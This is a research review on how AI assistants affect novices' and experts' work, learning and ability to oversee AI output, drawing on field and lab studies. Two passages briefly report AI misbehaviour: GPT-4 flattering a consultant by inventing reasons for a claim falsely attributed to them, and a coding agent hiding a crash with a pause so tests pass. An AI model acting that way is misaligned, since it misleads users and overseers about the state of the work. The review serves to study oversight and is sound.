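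Anthropic's study of coding sessions is more informative about oversight because it includes what happened after something went wrong. In sessions with clear signs of trouble, such as errors or failed tests, users rated as experts reached success backed by hard evidence 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. 19% of novices' troubled sessions failed with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Part of this gap, too, may come from the AI classifiers that rated the sessions. Intermediate users reached at least partial success about as often as experts, roughly 80% of the time, compared with 60% for novices. If this holds elsewhere, the first staff to use agents need to be competent, but not necessarily the most senior.

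The work people give to agents is also becoming harder. In a later study of 500 companies by Sarkar and Cursor, complex requests rose by 68% between July 2025 and March 2026, while simple ones rose by 22%. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, written by Melas-Kyriazi for Cursor, reports these figures but does not break them down by users' experience, and Cursor has an interest in the results. Harder requests should make judgement more valuable, though better models may supply some of that judgement.

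### METR's slowdown and what followed

In one well-known trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describe the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 developers to complete 246 real tasks in projects on which they had an average of five years' experience, and randomly chose the tasks for which AI was allowed. When it was, the developers mostly used Cursor.

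The 19% figure is weak evidence of what an experienced developer would gain from an agent today. *Agentic Much?* (2026) points out that the agent in the trial had limited capabilities and that developers used it interactively instead of letting it work alone. They accepted only 44% of the code it generated. Agents can now often finish a day's software work.

In February 2026, METR published a follow-up with some of the original developers and some new recruits. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, reports that METR warned of selection effects in the recruits' results and called those results "very weak evidence". A selection effect arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. For example, developers who depend on AI may refuse to join a trial that bans it on half their tasks, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. The follow-up therefore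 doesn't provide a reliable figure to replace the 19%.

Developers in the 2025 trial also misjudged how AI affected their speed, and this result has held up better. They expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after finishing the tasks they still believed it had made them 20% faster. They knew their projects very well but could not tell that the tool was slowing them down. The four veterans may be just as wrong if the support manager asks them after a month whether the assistant saves time, so the manager should also look at the records.

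### Practice with AI is a separate kind of experience

The METR developers had years of practice at their jobs but only moderate experience with AI. Becker and colleagues thought it plausible that much more practice with the tools would produce a speedup. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* highlights the one participant who had already used Cursor for more than 50 hours and worked 38% faster with it. This is weak evidence because it comes from one person, and someone who found Cursor useful from the start would be more likely to have used it for 50 hours.

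*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes industrial developers doing programming tasks with and without an agent on two days. The agent did not help them finish more tasks, work faster or write programs that worked better, and their inexperience with agents was a major reason. By the second day, the AI group had closed some of the gap in code quality and readability, but most of the gap in how well the programs worked remained. Knowing the job still mattered, because the agent did best on a repetitive task that the developers already understood well and could specify exactly.

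Practice with AI can also matter among people who know little about the subject. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had people comparable to early-career office workers teach themselves a technical subject with either AI or traditional materials. Skill at getting useful answers from the AI, filtering them and verifying them predicted how much AI helped, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of this skill gained little from AI or did worse with it. Because the participants were all at an early stage, the experiment can't show what ten years in a job would have added.

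In Anthropic's March 2026 report, long-standing users of Claude got successful responses more often than newer users. They may have improved with practice, or people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude before becoming long-standing users. The report gives no information on how long these users had been in their jobs.

Other results suggest that skill with AI cannot replace knowledge of the work. IG's technology specialists, whom Candelon and Bojinov describe as highly capable with AI tools, wrote the weakest articles. At BCG, the consultants with prompt training did worst on the case that GPT-4 got wrong. In Anthropic's coding sessions that produced code, people outside software occupations succeeded almost as often as people in them (29% against 34%). Anthropic's explanation is that understanding the problem matters more than being able to program.

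If good oversight requires both practice with the assistant and knowledge of the work, experienced staff can be ready sooner than novices. They could get the practice in weeks, while novices would need much longer to learn about refunds, payroll tax and what customers leave out of their complaints. This is a better argument for starting with experienced staff than seniority alone. However, nobody has measured how many weeks of practice a competent worker needs to become good at checking AI, and each new model may change what they have to learn.

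### Why juniors make unreliable teachers

Kate Kellogg of the MIT Sloan School of Management and colleagues advise employers not to rely on juniors to learn AI and teach it to their seniors. Companies often did this with earlier technologies, and an employer might try it with AI to combine the two kinds of experience. Their paper, *Don't Expect Juniors to Teach Senior Professionals to Use Generative AI*, draws on interviews with 78 of the BCG consultants in July and August 2023. According to MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues*, the juniors had one to two years of experience and had just used GPT-4 on the clothing company's problem. The interviewers asked them whether using AI might cause difficulties with their managers, and how they would deal with those difficulties.

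The researchers compared the juniors' answers with what specialists in generative AI recommend and found that the juniors lacked a deep understanding of what the AI could do. In the Society for Human Resource Management interview *Why Younger Workers Teaching Generative AI Can Be Risky*, Kellogg says that people who learn the tool on their own tend to overestimate its accuracy. Some had also given in when it kept defending its answers. When a consultant objected that an interviewee had never said the women's brand was better, GPT-4 apologised and then gave five reasons why it was better.

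The juniors also proposed changing people's habits when changing the tool would have worked better. To prevent complacency, they suggested training users to take responsibility for their work. Specialists would also alter the interface to show how uncertain an answer is. The juniors also looked for solutions within their own project, such as having managers review their prompts and the AI's responses. Kellogg considers this unrealistic because the volume would soon overwhelm the managers. A company could instead monitor the tool's accuracy centrally and demand changes from its developer, which a junior consultant has no power to do.

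Earlier research held that seniors resist learning from juniors because it threatens their status. MIT Sloan's *No shortcuts for Generative AI Upskilling* (2024) presents the new study as evidence of a different obstacle, the quality of the juniors' advice. But the researchers asked juniors what they would do and did not watch them teach. They also compared the answers with advice from specialists, not senior consultants. The study therefore gives companies a good reason not to leave the teaching to juniors, but it provides no evidence that seniors would teach better. Hila Lifshitz-Assaf, one of the researchers, says that managers understand the technology less well, and Kellogg says that companies should still learn from juniors' experiments.

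Accountability gives managers an advantage that doesn't depend on understanding AI. Lifshitz-Assaf points out that juniors are not accountable for the outcome in the way their managers are, which makes a fast and opaque tool more tempting to them. A manager who will have to explain a mistake to the client has more reason to look for it.

### Veterans who gain little or do not want the tool

The main objection is that simple assistants help experienced staff less than they help novices. At the software company, the best support workers' chats got slightly worse, and in the autocomplete trials by Cui and colleagues, experienced developers were less likely to adopt the tool. An employer that starts with experienced staff may give its first licences to people who don't use them.

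There is less evidence of outright resistance. *Generative AI in Action* reports a survey of Alibaba staff in which high performers rated the quality of the assistant's suggestions at 3.72 out of 5 and low performers at 3.83. That gap of about a tenth of a point shows only mild reserve, though high performers also gave lower ratings to every benefit the survey asked about. *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026) reports a larger difference. Among engineers with less than five years' experience, 78% found specific instructions in prompts effective, compared with 39% of those with more than fifteen. Such scepticism may help an early user who keeps looking for mistakes, but it is useless in one who gives up after the first bad answer.

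Experienced staff may also gain in ways that output figures don't measure. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a research review, describes a three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers. While the lawyers were using AI, it improved the juniors' drafting more than the seniors'. On a later task without AI, however, the benefit of having used it was concentrated among the seniors, and the juniors showed no average gain.

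Supporters can also accept that the veterans gain nothing, because they want the veterans to find the assistant's mistakes. But novices could have used the same licences to get more work done. At the software company's rates, giving four licences to first-month workers would add about 20 resolved chats a day, so the support team would resolve about 400 fewer chats if veterans used those licences for a trial of 20 working days.

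The trial is more likely to reveal common mistakes than rare ones. Suppose the four veterans together handle a sixth of the team's 1,000 weekly replies, or about 667 over four weeks. If 5% of the assistant's suggestions are wrong, they will see about 33 wrong ones, probably enough to reveal a refund rule that the assistant keeps getting wrong. But if a dangerous error occurs only once in 1,000 replies, there is about a 51% chance (0.999^667) that they never see it. Veterans who take the harder chats would also miss mistakes that the assistant makes on routine ones.

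The manager could do better by running the assistant on 3,000 old chats from the novices' queue and asking the veterans to mark its suggestions before any customer sees them. At two minutes per chat, this would take each veteran 25 hours. The chance that the rare error never appears would fall to about 5%, although the veterans would still have to recognise the error if it appeared.

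## The case for setting conditions of use before choosing by seniority

Two people with the same seniority can use the same assistant in very different ways. One novice on the support team might ask it why the company refuses certain refunds, then read the rule and write the reply. Another might send the assistant's draft unread, and so might a veteran at the end of a long shift. In the trial where programmers learned a new library, those who asked the AI for explanations did much better on the quiz than those who delegated the work to it.

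Supporters of a third answer therefore want employers to decide how people may use AI before deciding who gets it first. Novices could use the assistant for tasks they can already do unaided, or use a version that gives explanations but leaves them to work out the answer. Employers probably have more influence over this than individual workers do. *From Junior to Senior*, a study of ten junior and ten senior software engineers, concluded that company policies constrain how engineers divide work with AI more than the engineers' own preferences do.

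The table lists six conditions that researchers and practitioners have proposed, with a possible version of each for the support team.

| Condition | In the support team | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided practice first | Newcomers answer each type of request alone until they pass a test on it | Up to 98 resolved chats per newcomer for a first month without the assistant |
| Regular work without AI | Everyone works half a day a week with the assistant off | 2 or 3 resolved chats a week per newcomer, almost none per veteran |
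| Explanations only | The assistant points to the rule and asks a question, and the worker writes the reply | Slower replies, plus veterans' time to prepare the hints |
| Own answer first | The worker notes an answer before the suggestion appears | 8 hours a week for all 1,000 replies, or 50 minutes for one in ten |
| Tests without AI | Everyone takes a one-hour test each quarter | 24 hours a quarter, plus preparation and marking |
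| Veterans who teach | Each novice gets an hour a week with a veteran | 20 of the veterans' 140 weekly hours |

The estimate of lost chats uses the software company's gain of 0.7 resolved chats an hour for first-month workers. The other estimates assume a 35-hour week and 30 seconds to note an answer. Working without AI substantially reduces novices' output but hardly affects that of veterans, who gained nothing detectable from the assistant.

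### Doing the task unaided first

Medicine has the most explicit proposals for delaying access. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, suggest that hospitals should perhaps restrict AI tools until trainees have basic clinical competence. The group, which includes eye doctors and members of Lufthansa's flight safety department, draws on aviation's experience with automation and on studies in which people learned less deeply with AI tools. Neither kind of evidence shows how long a hospital should wait or what counts as basic competence.

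Guidelines from October 2026 for sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, take a similar view. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* warns that trainees who learn anatomy and measurement only with AI may never be able to recognise its mistakes. It endorses an editorial calling for courses to keep unaided scanning and add AI literacy, a basic understanding of how AI works and where it fails. The guidelines acknowledge that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in sonographers.

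Medical schools seem to have taken up AI literacy more readily. *Development of AI competencies within the medical curriculum*, a review from August 2026, found that literacy was the central aim in most of the studies it covered. Literacy is useful but doesn't replace practice. A student can learn in a lecture that AI sometimes measures scans wrongly, but needs scanning experience to notice when it does.

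Some junior developers say they already limit their own use in this way. *Verification-Conditioned Use* reports on interviews with 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil, and found that their ability to check the result influenced their use of AI more than deadlines or difficulty did. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do." They typically used it for page layouts, tests and forgotten syntax, and avoided it for business rules and overall system design. Length of experience did not explain who was careful. A developer with one year in the job and an intern with four months both refused to use code they did not understand.

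Two of the thirteen described breaking the rule. One connected a program to Google Maps without knowing the subject, asked a colleague to review the work and still felt uneasy. Another let AI write a business rule they didn't understand for a financial project. The client spotted the mistake, and the developer's team had to reverse operations in the project.

These are self-reports, and people may describe their habits as more disciplined than they are. Nearly all of them said that AI makes people dependent, but nearly all denied that it had happened to them. People can also overestimate their ability to check an answer.

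A manager could replace this self-assessment with a test using planted errors, but a short test would pass too many people by luck. With ten planted errors and a pass mark of eight, a novice who catches 60% of errors would pass about one time in six. With twenty planted errors and a pass mark of sixteen, the novice's chance of passing falls to about one in twenty.

If the support manager applied such a test to each type of request, the four veterans would probably pass every test at once. The novices might pass the one for password resets within weeks and the one for payroll tax much later. For difficult requests, then, staff would get AI in much the same order as if the manager had given it to experienced staff first. The manager would also give up some of the largest gains in output, because novices would have to work without AI on the problems they had personally met least often, which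 is where workers at the software company gained most.

### Hints instead of answers

An assistant that explains without answering could help novices with unfamiliar problems while leaving them some of the work. In *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, Russinovich and Hanselman, both senior figures at Microsoft, propose a beginners' mode of this kind for coding assistants. It would question learners before generating any code, explain its steps, quiz them on the main decisions and track their weaknesses. The paper includes no trial of the mode, and the best evidence on the idea comes from a school.

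*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) describes an experiment that gave nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school different kinds of help with mathematics. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or computers. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had practised.

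During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had a tutoring version of the same chatbot. Its hidden instructions included the correct solution to each problem, the mistakes pupils usually make, and a direction to give hints without giving away the answer.

| Help during practice | Average practice score | Average exam score without AI |
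|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutoring version | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Each AI group's score is the average of the group without AI plus the estimated effect of the tool. The unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutoring version raised practice scores by 127%, and its pupils did about as well in the exam as pupils who had never had AI. The hints therefore avoided the harm but produced no extra learning detectable in the exam.

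An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, examines what caused the harm. The pupils' most common message to the unrestricted chatbot was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent it that message repeatedly, its answers were right only 51% of the time. But exam scores did not fall clearly further on problems where the chatbot had made reasoning errors more often. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the harm came mostly from pupils using the chatbot as a crutch, and much less from its errors misleading them.

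The pupils did not notice the difference. Those with the unrestricted chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutoring version thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they would have without it. If a manager lets novices choose the mode that seems to teach them most, some will probably choose badly.

A workplace version would be harder to build. Teachers had prepared material for 57 practice problems, each with a known answer. The four veterans could do the same for the team's most common requests, but they couldn't write solutions in advance for every complaint. For the rest, the hints would come from a model that may have the refund rule wrong. The experiment gave the model correct solutions and also had it withhold answers from pupils, so it can't show how well hints would work without those solutions. The exam came straight after practice, so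 it also doesn't show what the pupils knew a month later.

### Thinking before the AI answers

Another way to keep people working is to make them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Russinovich and Hanselman quote Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and educator, who would give learners a chance to guess a solution before showing it to them. Based on a study of diagnostic work, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) also suggests that learners attempt a problem before consulting the tool.

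*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments that support setting conditions on when people use AI. In one, students who had to produce their own ideas before consulting a language model did no better at first, but gained most on a later task without it. In the other, people who began office tasks without AI preserved more of their critical thinking and remembered the material better, provided they had enough time, which support workers with two customers waiting may not have.

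The answers novices write down would also show the support manager why errors get through. If a novice writes down the correct refund rule but then sends the assistant's wrong one, the novice knew the rule and deferred to the assistant. If both answers are wrong, the novice needs to learn the rule. Ordinary records don't distinguish these cases because they show the same bad reply in both.

For longer tasks, thinking first mostly means planning. Kewenig and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested this in an experiment published in October 2026. They had 297 people in the United States write two workplace briefs with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid working. Before the AI drafted the first brief, about half the participants had to answer extra prompts about who would read it, what it should achieve and how to divide up the task. Nobody had to answer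 these prompts for the second brief.

People with the prompts took 28 minutes on the first brief, while the others took 16. An AI model scored the prompted briefs 0.09 points higher on a four-point scale. Human raters, who read about a fifth of the briefs, scored the prompted ones 0.44 points higher. But the raters saw the briefs with their formatting, and the prompted briefs had more headings, which may have impressed them.

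The benefit carried over to the second brief, which took both groups about 11 minutes. People who had used the prompts gave the AI clearer instructions, and their briefs scored 0.07 points higher. In a survey three days later, 65% of them could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others, though only 159 people responded.

This is decent evidence that a short exercise can teach people to instruct AI better, at least for the next half hour. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because everyone still had the AI for the second brief and the researchers did not measure whether anyone caught the AI's errors.

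### Work and tests with the AI off

Ong and colleagues want practising clinicians to do a minimum amount of work without AI, much as airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions are easy. Hospitals could use these cases as a baseline to see whether a doctor's unaided performance was falling. They also suggest unannounced "surprise breaks" from AI, and simulations in which the AI fails and clinicians must decide whether to override it. They point out that Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease regularly measures how accurately its staff grade images, while most doctors face no such check after their specialist exams. These measures would help a hospital detect a loss of skill, but Ong and colleagues don't specify how much unaided work is needed to prevent one.

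Formal tests are a stricter version of the same idea. Yao reports that a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested allowing unrestricted AI on assignments in courses whose main assessment forbids it. Students could practise however they liked, but would have to show what they had learned without using AI in the assessment.

Yao's own study of what such tests reveal follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. In practice, nothing stops people from using AI there. Some of the users also reached the International Collegiate Programming Contest or the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants must pass qualifying rounds and supervisors keep AI out of the finals.

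Yao could not see who used AI, so he or she inferred it from practice records. People who submit AI-written code should solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem, and make fewer quick retries after a failure, since it is hard to debug code they did not write. Among users who had not reached the contests, those who showed this pattern more strongly improved less. An increase of one standard deviation in the pattern was associated with a skill rating gain about 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of 300. Among users who had reached the contests, Yao found no clear relationship.

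In the collegiate contest, the relationship was reversed for people who had started competing after AI coding tools appeared. Those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI-like pattern were on teams that solved slightly more problems, about 0.16 more for a one-standard-deviation shift, where the average was 4.8. Yao's explanation is that similar practice records can come from learners who have AI do the practice for them and from learners who use it to get more out of their own effort, and that qualifying rounds without AI remove most of the first group.

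The explanation fits the findings, but the evidence for it is suggestive at best. The change in practice did not coincide closely with the release of AI tools, and it was largest on the problems that AI handled worst, so something other than AI may have caused part of it. The contest result is based on 67 contestants from the AI era. When Yao loosened the definition of an active user, the AI-like pattern predicted smaller rating gains among contestants too.

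Even if Yao is right, a test can reveal skill without creating any. The contests could turn weak candidates away, but the support manager has already hired the twenty novices, so those who fail would have to return to unaided practice. People may also practise more seriously when they know a test is coming. Yao's data cannot separate that effect from selection.

### Veterans who teach

Russinovich and Hanselman's main proposal is about people. InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer* (2026) describes their article as a peer-reviewed opinion piece. They believe that AI agents greatly speed up senior engineers but slow down juniors, who lack the judgement to direct and check the agents. In their view, this gives companies a reason to stop hiring juniors, which would eventually leave them without seniors.

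In one example of what juniors might miss, a program kept crashing because two of its parts interfered with each other when they ran at certain times. An AI agent inserted a short pause, which hid the fault without fixing it. A junior might have accepted the change because the tests now passed, and it took an engineer who understood that kind of fault to object.

Russinovich and Hanselman propose pairing juniors with trained mentors, called preceptors, on real product teams for at least a year. Each preceptor would take three to five learners, involve them in directing and reviewing the AI's work, and read their chat logs to find gaps in their knowledge. Companies would have to accept that juniors reduce a team's capacity at first. With five learners each, the support team's four veterans could just cover the twenty novices, if all four were willing and able to teach. With three each, the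 team would need seven preceptors. Russinovich and Hanselman give examples of AI's mistakes but no results from a mentoring programme, so the benefit is still a matter of judgement.

In 12 of the 13 interviews with Brazilian developers, juniors said they no longer asked seniors how to implement something, because AI told them. Instead, they asked whether the result fitted the company's rules. These are better questions, but the old ones showed seniors what juniors didn't know. *Verification-Conditioned Use* therefore advises mentors to take the initiative and ask juniors about the basics.

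*From Junior to Senior* proposes a lighter arrangement in which juniors record and justify their most important prompts, and seniors review these with the code. Kellogg objects that managers would be overwhelmed by the volume of prompts to review, but this is less of a problem if juniors submit only a selection. However, juniors then decide what seniors see, and may leave out the prompt where a misunderstanding began.

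### Deadlines

Workers in a hurry will skip the slower way of using AI if they can, and Alibaba's staff reported relying on their assistant most at busy times. In the experiment by Kewenig and colleagues, 119 of the 297 participants copied much of the task's wording into a prompt for the second brief, even though the best briefs earned a bonus. People who used the planning prompts also rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control, even though their work was better. Staff would probably tell a manager who asked about the planning step that it should be dropped.

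Three of the Brazilian developers worked at companies where deadlines were already set on the assumption that they would use AI. One of them was the developer whose faulty business rule reached the client. One case can't show that pressure caused the mistake, but it is the kind of mistake to expect if the objection is right.

Some conditions would be easier to maintain than others when staff are busy. The manager can decide which requests the assistant answers, schedule the tests and switch the AI off for half a day, and workers cannot skip these to save time. Requiring workers to enter their own answer before they see the AI's suggestion relies on them to make the effort hundreds of times, and anyone can type a single letter in the box to make the suggestion appear. Workers can also get around an explanation-only mode by using an unrestricted chatbot on their phones. In the Turkish school,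 a teacher and another member of staff stood in each classroom to make sure pupils used no other websites. If novices respond to a slow official tool by pasting customers' messages into a private account, the manager has less oversight than an ordinary assistant would have allowed.

The manager can weaken the incentive by lowering the weekly target. Suppose a novice resolves 2.5 chats an hour with the assistant and 1.8 without it. Working half a day (3.5 hours) without it then means 3.5 × (2.5 − 1.8) = 2.45 fewer chats, so a weekly target of about 87 should fall to 85. If it stays at 87, the novice has to make up the difference by checking less during the rest of the week.

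Suspending the requirement for noted answers when the queue is long would remove the check at the hours when staff are most likely to follow the assistant without thinking. Asking for noted answers on one reply in twenty throughout the day would cover those hours too. It would also take less time than asking for them on one in ten during quiet hours only, if most replies go out in quiet hours.

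## Do novices learn while they use AI?

The conditions described above take time and reduce output, and an employer needs them only if novices who use an ordinary assistant learn too little. Help from AI raised people's later unaided scores in some experiments and lowered them in others.

Output figures can't show whether novices are learning. Suppose two novices on the support team each resolve 2.5 chats an hour with the assistant, so the manager's dashboard shows the same figure for both. Without the assistant, one resolves 2.2 and the other 1.7. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) measures learning as the change in unaided performance over a period of use, which may be positive, zero or negative while output rises.

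AI companies' usage records cover millions of conversations, but they don't include tests of how well users perform without AI. Support agents who had used AI stayed fast during AI outages, which suggests that using it can improve unaided performance. But the lower exam results of Turkish pupils who had used AI show that unaided performance can also suffer.

### Programmers learning a new library

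The programmers' quiz scores mentioned earlier come from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, in which Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 people learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All used Python at least once a week and had tried AI coding tools, but none had used Trio.

Twenty-six people, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. The other 26 had only the instructions and web search. Both groups had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and the second was to write a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. The researchers asked everyone to finish as fast as possible and paid a flat $150. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

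The AI group finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). All 26 people with AI completed the second task, compared with 22 of those without it.

The AI group did clearly worse on the quiz, averaging 0.738 standard deviations below the other group (Cohen's d, which divides the gap between the averages by the typical spread of scores). If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user did about as well as someone at the 23rd percentile of the other group. If AI use had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear in about one in a hundred such experiments (p = 0.010). But the experiment had only 52 people, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

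The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose faults in code, and narrowest on questions about what a piece of code does. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the errors people met while working. The median person without AI ran into three errors, and the median AI user ran into one. Fixing some of these errors can teach people about Trio. For example, Trio raises an error when a programmer passes it the result of a function instead of the function itself, and to fix this, the programmer has to understand how Trio starts its tasks. The researchers did not preregister the breakdown by question type, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score. But it is the result that matters most for oversight, because people have to be able to find faults in code to catch the ones AI introduces.

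### Two misreadings of the result

The Next Web's article describes the participants as mostly junior engineers, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for seven years or more, and only four for three years or less. They were new to Trio, not to programming, so the experiment provides very little evidence about people in the first months of a career. It is better evidence that experience in a trade doesn't protect someone learning a new part of it, because the AI group averaged lower at every level of coding experience. If the support team's company launches a payroll product next spring, the four veterans will be novices at it too.

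Shen and Tamkin's figures for the size of the loss are inconsistent. They report a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz and call it 17%, but 4.15 ÷ 27 is 15.4%. The two groups' averages, about 50% and 67%, differ by 17 percentage points, which would be 4.6 points on the quiz. The paper does not explain the mismatch. Fan's wording, "17% lower", is also misleading, because a fall from 67 to 50 is a drop of about a quarter.

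### Six ways of using the assistant

The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern of use | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had AI find or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
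| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the twelve in the last three averaged about 69%. People without AI averaged 67%, so the more thoughtful AI users mostly matched them. Only the two people in the last row scored much higher, and a group that small could do so by luck.

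Some participants typed out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it. They took longer and scored no better on the quiz, so making novices retype the assistant's replies would probably waste their time.

### Students who learned more with AI

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Most knew little about their topic beforehand. A randomly chosen half could use AI, including ChatGPT running GPT-4o, while the others could use the web without AI. Everyone then took a five-question test without help. About a week later, they returned to take a ten-question test and write another essay, again without AI. Nobody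 had told them to expect these, and none had studied in between.

On the first test, students without AI got 56.3% right, and access to AI added 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations), enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. A week later, students without AI got 50.0% right, and access added 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations). Students with access also scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on the second essay. Both later gains fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068 for the test and 0.083 for the essay).

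The first gain may be too high because more students with AI broke the rules during that test. When Contractor and Reyes left out those who admitted it, the gain fell to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the smaller figure is more trustworthy.

Both groups studied for about 33 minutes. Students with access to AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Roughly a third of the students with access to the ChatGPT account never used it, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the effect of access.

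Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other trials in which students used AI and later took a test without it. On average, AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29, so the Middlebury result looks typical. However, Contractor and Reyes left out working professionals and people recruited online, so the pool excludes the Trio experiment and several other trials with negative results. They also included trials of AI tools that teachers or researchers had adapted for learning, which few employers provide.

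### Fractions with the answers on hand

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 people recruited online and analyzes data from 1,058 of them. Two trials tested fraction arithmetic and one tested reading comprehension. A randomly chosen group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction trials, the researchers had already given GPT-5 the solutions, so a person could type "answer?" and get the right one. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on correct answers.

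| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers removed people who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could solve three with AI's help. They dropped 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, which left more people who were weak at fractions in the AI group. In the second trial, they screened people with an unaided pretest instead. The loss shrank to six percentage points, which is still unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019), but the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

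These adults had learned fractions at school and would not have forgotten them in fifteen minutes. The AI group had missed some practice that the others got, and some of its members seem to have become less willing to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that after instant answers, unaided work feels slower and harder than before. That would matter for oversight, because checking a suggested reply is also slow work that a person can skip. However, the test came immediately after the AI was taken away, and the effect might be gone by the next day.

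### A price on every hint

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) varied how tempting it was to ask for help. In the study, 124 adults solved logic puzzles in which five clues determine the order of six objects. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with help available to two of the three groups, then alone again. A solved puzzle earned one point. Each request for help revealed the correct place of one object, with 0.1 points deducted in one group and 0.18 in the other. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right.

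All three groups improved with practice. Between the first and last phases, people with no help available gained 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive help 1.66 and those with cheap help 1.32. We would expect this order if help displaces learning, but the evidence is weak, because even the gap between no help and cheap help passes only a lenient statistical test. In the last phase, all three groups were equally accurate, but people who had cheap help earlier took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had none.

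The study is more useful for showing that output figures can mislead. Wu and colleagues tried to predict how well each person would do alone at the end from their performance in the middle phase. The predictions were too high for people who had used help and too low for those who had not. A manager who uses novices' output with the assistant to decide which of them can work unsupervised would likewise overestimate them.

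### People choose how they use AI

In all these experiments, people who did more of the thinking themselves tended to do better afterwards. In the second fraction trial, the 61% of participants with AI who said they had used it mainly to get answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. At Middlebury, students who had used AI only for explanations and feedback kept most of their advantage on the test for a week. The seven students who had AI write for them produced far better first essays than students without AI, but their second essays were no better. In the puzzle study, each extra minute spent working alone, out of 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy at the end, while the number of requests for help did not predict accuracy.

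The researchers randomized only who could use AI, or what it cost. People chose for themselves how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their learning. The results therefore don't show that asking for explanations makes people learn.

Suppose ten of the support team's twenty novices are quick learners who would score 80 on a test, and ten are slower learners who would score 50, however they used the assistant. Eight of the quick learners ask the assistant for explanations, and so do two of the slower ones. Those ten will average (8 × 80 + 2 × 50) ÷ 10 = 74, and the ten who don't ask will average 56. The manager will see an 18-point advantage for those who asked, even though the explanations had no effect on anyone's score.

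Something similar happened in the second fraction trial. The 37 people who had AI but said they never used it later solved 89% of the problems alone, compared with 77% for people who had no AI. Both groups practiced without AI, so it can hardly explain the difference. The non-users must have been more able or more motivated to begin with. Yet the two groups had scored about the same on the pretest, so an employer can't remove the problem with a short test at the start.

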